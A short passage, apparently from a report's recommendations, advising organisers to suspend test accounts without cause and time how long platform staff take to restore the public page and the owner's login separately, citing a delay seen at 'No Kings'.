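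The organisers should also suspend a few test accounts without cause and measure how long staff take to restore them. They should time the public page and the owner's login separately, because at No Kings the login came back more than two and a half hours after the page.
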